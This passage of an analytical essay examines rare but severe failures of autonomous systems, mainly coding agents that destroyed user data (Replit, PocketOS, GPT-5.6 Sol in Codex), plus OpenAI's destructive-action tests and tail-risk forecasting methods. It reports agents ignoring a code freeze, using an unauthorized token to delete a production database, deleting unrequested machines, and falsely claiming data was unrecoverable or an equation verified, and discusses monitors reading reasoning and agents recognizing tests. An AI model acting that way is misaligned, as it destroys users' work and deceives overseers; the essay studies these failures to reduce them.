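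### Lower overall harm and a known fault

Waymo answered criticism in Austin by pointing out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. An earlier update to its crash statistics estimated that it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Taking the cars off the road for eight hours a day could therefore do harm if people drove instead. By Waymo's figures for Austin, there would be two to three more injury crashes for every million miles driven by people instead of its taxis. No child is known to have been hurt in the school bus incidents.

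This is a serious argument against a long pause, but it depends on who would drive the extra miles. Some passengers might take a bus or stay at home, and the taxis drive some of their miles empty.

Koopman replies that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation, not just on average. A person who passed a school bus could not avoid a ticket by pointing to years without a crash. Koopman would keep the cars away from loading buses until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem, and suggests several ways to do this without suspending the whole service. School districts publish where and when their buses stop, so Waymo could route its cars around those stops. The cars could also treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show.

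Taken literally, Koopman's standard would be very hard to meet, since even an excellent driving system will probably be worse than a careful person at something. The standard is more reasonable for a fault that is known, keeps recurring and has a clear correct response. Waymo seems to accept part of this. One of its managers told Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also have to follow the rules of the road.

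A repair carries some risk, because the August update that caused the illegal passes was also meant to be an improvement. That is a reason to test the next update carefully around school buses. But the low crash rate does not justify tolerating the violations, since the cars can wait for school buses and still avoid injuring people elsewhere.

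## Coding agents that delete data

Coding agents write programs and run commands on a user's computer or servers, where a single wrong command can destroy months of work. As with Waymo and school buses, the companies that make these agents have not published how many sessions their agents complete for each such accident. But several people who lost data have described in detail what happened.

### Replit's agent and the code freeze

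In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, he had spent more than 100 hours on it over nine days. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post from 18 July in which Lemkin wrote that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages the day before and made them much better. Then the agent deleted the live production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

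Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. When questioned, the agent said it had acted without authorization, according to Fortune (2025). In a message that SaaStr quotes, it wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty.

The deletion looks like a lapse, since the agent had worked on the app for days without destroying its data. Ignoring the freeze looks more like a missing skill, because Lemkin complained in his post that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". The freeze was only a written request, and the agent still had write access to the live database.

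The agent also wrote that the data was gone for good. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. The Stack points out that Replit had already documented that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's later fixes included separating databases so that work on an app would not touch its live data.

### A nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking management software for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what followed.

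The agent found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the job and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway knew about this difference, which an employee explains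 in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about the deletion of another customer's volume 11 days earlier.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from Crane's customers, who had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane wrote the account about 30 hours after the deletion, when it was still unclear whether Railway could recover the rest. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies at another site. Delete commands sent by programs now have the same 48-hour delay, a change Railway (2026) says it made because of this case.

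### Home directories and GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted their files. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, lists the best-known cases. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had asked for. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, lost nearly every file on a Mac during a cleanup task. The session had been running for an hour and 21 minutes before the deletion, according to Hyrax (2026).

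Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. On many computers, a variable called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder, but made what Sottiaux calls an "honest mistake" and deleted the user's personal folder instead. Presumably the change to $HOME had not taken effect in the part of the session where the cleanup command ran; otherwise the command would have been harmless.

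Sottiaux wrote that this happened most often in full access mode, with no sandbox to keep the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer and with Codex's automatic reviewer of risky commands turned off. The explanation fits Shumer's loss well but not Lemos's, since running destructive tests on a live database has nothing to do with $HOME.

A personal computer has no hosting company that might restore its data, so recovery depends on whether the owner kept a backup. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI changed Codex so that deletion commands verify their target first. According to 0dev, OpenAI also told the agent not to reuse system variables and gave the model further safety training.

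### Tests for destructive actions

An ordinary coding benchmark would almost certainly miss lapses this rare. If an agent destroys data in one session out of 100,000, it has about a 0.5% chance of doing so during a benchmark of 500 tasks. A single case would lower the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. It might not lower the score at all, because the grading program usually checks only whether the new code works, and the testers discard the simulated computer afterwards.

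OpenAI therefore tests for destructive actions separately. Its models were more likely to attempt them when a user's edits appeared during a job, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). An agent that finds unexpected changes may treat them as a fault and undo them. During training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. The test measures how often a model preserves such edits. Scores come from the addendum, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

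| Model | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (smaller) | – | – | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | – | – | 0.73 |

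Training alone may not explain the jump to 0.88. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI also added instructions for the model to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to work without such extra cautionary instructions, which may account for part of the later drop.

An agent could get a perfect score by doing nothing, so the July card adds a measure that also requires the agent to do the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 0.44 on it, which hides a difference in safety, since Sol overwrote data in 17% of the test runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. Sol scored as high because it completed more of the tasks in which it left the data alone.

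These percentages are much higher than the rate in ordinary use because the testers plant a conflict in every task. If conflicting edits occurred in one session out of 1,000 and Sol overwrote them 17% of the time, it would destroy a user's work in about one session out of 5,900. The overwriting is a triggered lapse, so its real rate depends on how often people edit files while an agent is working on them.

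A good score on one test is also weak evidence of how an agent will do on a slightly different one. In April, OpenAI reported a test in which the agent had to undo its own changes after a long session and keep the user's. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the ordinary test, preserved the user's work in only 8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 57%. Neither test resembles deleting a home directory, and the first reports of such deletions came within about a week of the July card.

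To look for problems that no planned test covered, OpenAI cut off records of its staff's coding sessions partway and had GPT-5.6 Sol continue them, while another model simulated the results of Sol's commands. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a judging model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low and advised users to supervise the agent during long jobs.

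Outside tests support this. *SABER* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of destructive behaviour in which coding agents rarely objected before running an unsafe command. The next generation may be better, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

### Frequency, severity and use

The expected harm from lapses is a product:

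expected harm per day = lapses per session × average damage per lapse × sessions per day.

An agent that destroys data once in 100,000 sessions will seem safe to nearly everyone who uses it. A person who ran ten sessions every working day would lose data about once in 40 years. But if the agent runs a million sessions a day, about ten people lose data every day. If its developer then halves the failure rate while use quadruples, twice as many people lose data.

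The damage varies even more than the frequency. Suppose that most of the ten daily lapses cost an hour or two of work, about one costs weeks of it, and one in 1,000 ruins a business:

| Damage | Share of lapses | Cost of each | How often | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An hour or two of work | 90% | $100 | Nine a day | $900 |
| Weeks of work | 9.9% | $10,000 | About one a day | $9,900 |
| A business's data, for good | 0.1% | $5 million | Once in 100 days | $50,000 |

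Total damage averages $60,800 a day, or about six cents per session, and 82% of it comes from the rarest event. A developer who reviewed a month of incidents would have a 74% chance of seeing no such event, and would then greatly underestimate the average damage.

Six cents is small beside the value of a session that saves someone an afternoon, so the average net benefit across all users would still be positive. But the loss falls on a few people, and some of them, such as Crane's customers, never chose to use a coding agent.

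Safety scores for agents can miss this too. Rabanser and colleagues define their safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Their severity scale runs from 0.25 to 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest, but the costs in the table differ by a factor of 50,000. An agent whose only violation in 100,000 tasks was of the worst kind would score 0.99999. For comparison, they cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

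News reports don't establish the current lapse rate either. Sottiaux wrote that such deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026). OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports, but the same number of deletions would mean a rate 100 times higher in 100,000 sessions than in ten million. Many people who lose a folder never report it. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 sessions without a deletion.

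### Trust in an agent that is usually right

OpenAI's advice to supervise the agent gets harder to follow as the agent improves. Suppose Codex asks for approval 20 times per session and one session in 100,000 contains a destructive command. Users then approve about two million requests for every one they should refuse. Hardly anyone will read them all carefully, and users who find the requests tedious can turn them off. The people who lost data in July had apparently done so. Codex's default mode asks for frequent approvals, but according to Hyrax, both Shumer and Lemos had chosen full access.

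The other cases show similar trust. Lemkin eagerly went back each morning to working with an agent known to ignore freezes, and left it connected to the live database. The Stack notes that he also seems at first to have believed the agent's claim that nothing could be undone, although the documentation contradicted it. Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for what it considered the best model on the market and had given it explicit safety rules. A human check also failed at Waymo, when a remote assistant misjudged a school bus.

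This is evidence that people give capable agents a lot of freedom, but it doesn't measure how quickly people's checking declines. The cases are also a biased sample, because a user who read a dangerous command and refused it would have had no incident to report.

### Permissions, backups and confirmation steps

The opposing view is that developers don't need to eliminate the last lapses, because ordinary precautions can limit the damage for much less money. Vaughan writes that none of the reported GPT-5.6 deletions happened behind Codex's sandbox or its approval steps. Sottiaux is more cautious, saying that they "most commonly" happened without these protections. By default, the sandbox cuts off the agent's network access and lets it change files only in the current project, so an agent that mistakenly tries to delete $HOME gets an error message.

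If 99% of deletions can be undone, permanent losses fall from one in 100,000 sessions to one in 10 million. Making the model 100 times more reliable would have the same effect, but proving that improvement would take about 30 million sessions without a failure. Railway, by contrast, put its 48-hour delay in place within about a week. A delay also protects against unforeseen agent lapses, human mistakes and faulty scripts.

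The PocketOS incident shows how precautions can fail, though. Railway had an undo period only for deletions made in its dashboard, and the agent deleted the data another way. The most convenient backups were stored in the same volume as the data. The rule against destructive commands was in the agent's instructions, which Crane calls "advisory, not enforcing". Crane wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a message to a person's phone, since an agent that can send a delete command can usually also type "DELETE" to confirm it.

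Undo features also can't reverse some of the actions that worried OpenAI, such as uploading passwords or personal data to an outside service. And even though Railway eventually recovered the bookings, Crane's customers spent a Saturday without them.

Precautions are still the better first investment. They are cheap, a company can test them by deleting something on purpose, and a sandbox or a delay in the right place would have made all three cases minor. But they work only where someone has set them up, and the users who trust the agent most are the most likely to switch them off. Reducing the lapse rate protects those users too.

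### Forecasting the worst case among many more queries

Developers want to know before release how bad the rarest behaviour will be. Jones and colleagues found a way to estimate this from an ordinary-sized test, using each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer was even if it never appeared.

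Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and a few have much higher ones. Jones and colleagues rank the queries and look only at the top of the list. They convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among many more queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method.

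If each probability is written as 10^(−x), the straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the x of the worst query by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01% (x = 4) and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1% (x = 3), the factor is three quarters.

| Queries | x for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
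|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

No query in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of producing the behaviour, but among a million users' queries, the worst would produce it about once in 18 attempts. The same line gives the share of queries above any threshold. For example, about one query in seven million would have more than a 10% chance of producing the behaviour.

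The forecasts remained useful for up to a thousand times more queries than the test contained. In every setting, Jones and colleagues could usefully predict how many queries would cross a threshold that none had crossed in the test. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the logarithms of all the probabilities, moderately underestimated the worst case and greatly underestimated the number of dangerous queries. The table shows why the second error is larger. Estimating the worst of a million queries at 2.1% instead of 5.4% is wrong by a factor of 2.6, but it makes such queries look ten times rarer than they are.

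*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes the idea further, with a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If one query in a million exceeds τ, this chance is 63% after a million queries and 95% after three million.

OpenAI forecasts problem rates more directly, by having a new model answer a sample of past users' conversations and counting the problems. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates for misbehaviour in ChatGPT were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In a similar check on forbidden content, the errors were larger for rarer categories. Counting requires at least a few cases, so estimating a rate of one in 100,000 takes several hundred thousand samples. The Gumbel-tail method can estimate the rates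 of problems too rare to appear in its sample.

Both approaches assume that future queries resemble the tested ones. A new tool, or a token left in an unexpected file, could create a kind of danger that was absent from the tested queries and that the line would not predict. Coding agents are also harder to forecast than single answers. A deletion may depend on dozens of earlier commands and their results, so a tester would have to replay whole sessions to estimate its probability.

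### Lapse, overreach or deliberate act

After an agent deletes data, people want to know whether it did so by mistake or on purpose. "On purpose" can mean, without implying any feelings, that the agent had the relevant facts, including that the user would object, and deleted the data anyway because doing so served some aim.

Many agent actions are deliberate but don't suggest a hidden plan. For example, one OpenAI user authorized Sol to delete three remote computers, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it deleted numbers 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and unsaved work on one of them may have been lost. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to the assumption that whatever the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed. It reserves its highest severity level for acts that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and had seen none from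 Sol.

The PocketOS deletion seems to combine a mistake with overreach. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it destroyed the production data by mistake. But it had also searched for a token it hadn't been given and used it to do something nobody had requested. Better knowledge of Railway's storage would have prevented the mistake but not the overreach.

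However, the agent's own explanation is weak evidence. Crane calls it a confession, but the model wrote it after the deletion, in reply to an angry question, when it could read the record of the session. A model asked why it deleted a database will write something that fits the record, whatever led to the deletion. The same problem applies to the Replit agent's "panic" and to Gemini's in *Pokémon*.

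The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more useful. OpenAI classifies misbehaviour by reading it, and in OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than monitors given only the actions. In one case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had verified an equation, but its earlier reasoning showed that it knew it had not, which makes the false claim hard to call a lapse. Sol also describes planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 did, which makes them easier to catch. But finding no bad intention in the reasoning is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model may leave out what influenced it.

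An investigator can learn more by replaying the session many times from just before the deletion, in a copy of the original system. The share of replays that end in a deletion estimates how likely that outcome was. Changing one fact at a time then tests possible reasons for the deletion. If the PocketOS agent almost never deleted the volume after reading that it held production data, a false belief would be the likely cause. If it still deleted the volume, it was disregarding the harm. Variation between replays would not distinguish these explanations, since it doesn't show whether a model has a goal. An agent might also act differently if it recognized the copy as a test.

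A single incident rarely provides this much evidence. After the deletion, Replit's agent falsely claimed that the data was beyond recovery, and SaaStr describes this claim as an attempt at concealment. But agents often get technical facts wrong, so they may also make such claims after accidental deletions. Suppose one deletion in 100 is deliberate, and agents make the claim after 60% of deliberate deletions and 30% of accidental ones. The claim then raises the probability that the deletion was deliberate from 1% to only about 2%. Records of many deletions would be more informative, especially if false claims were common after deletions but rare after harmless mistakes.
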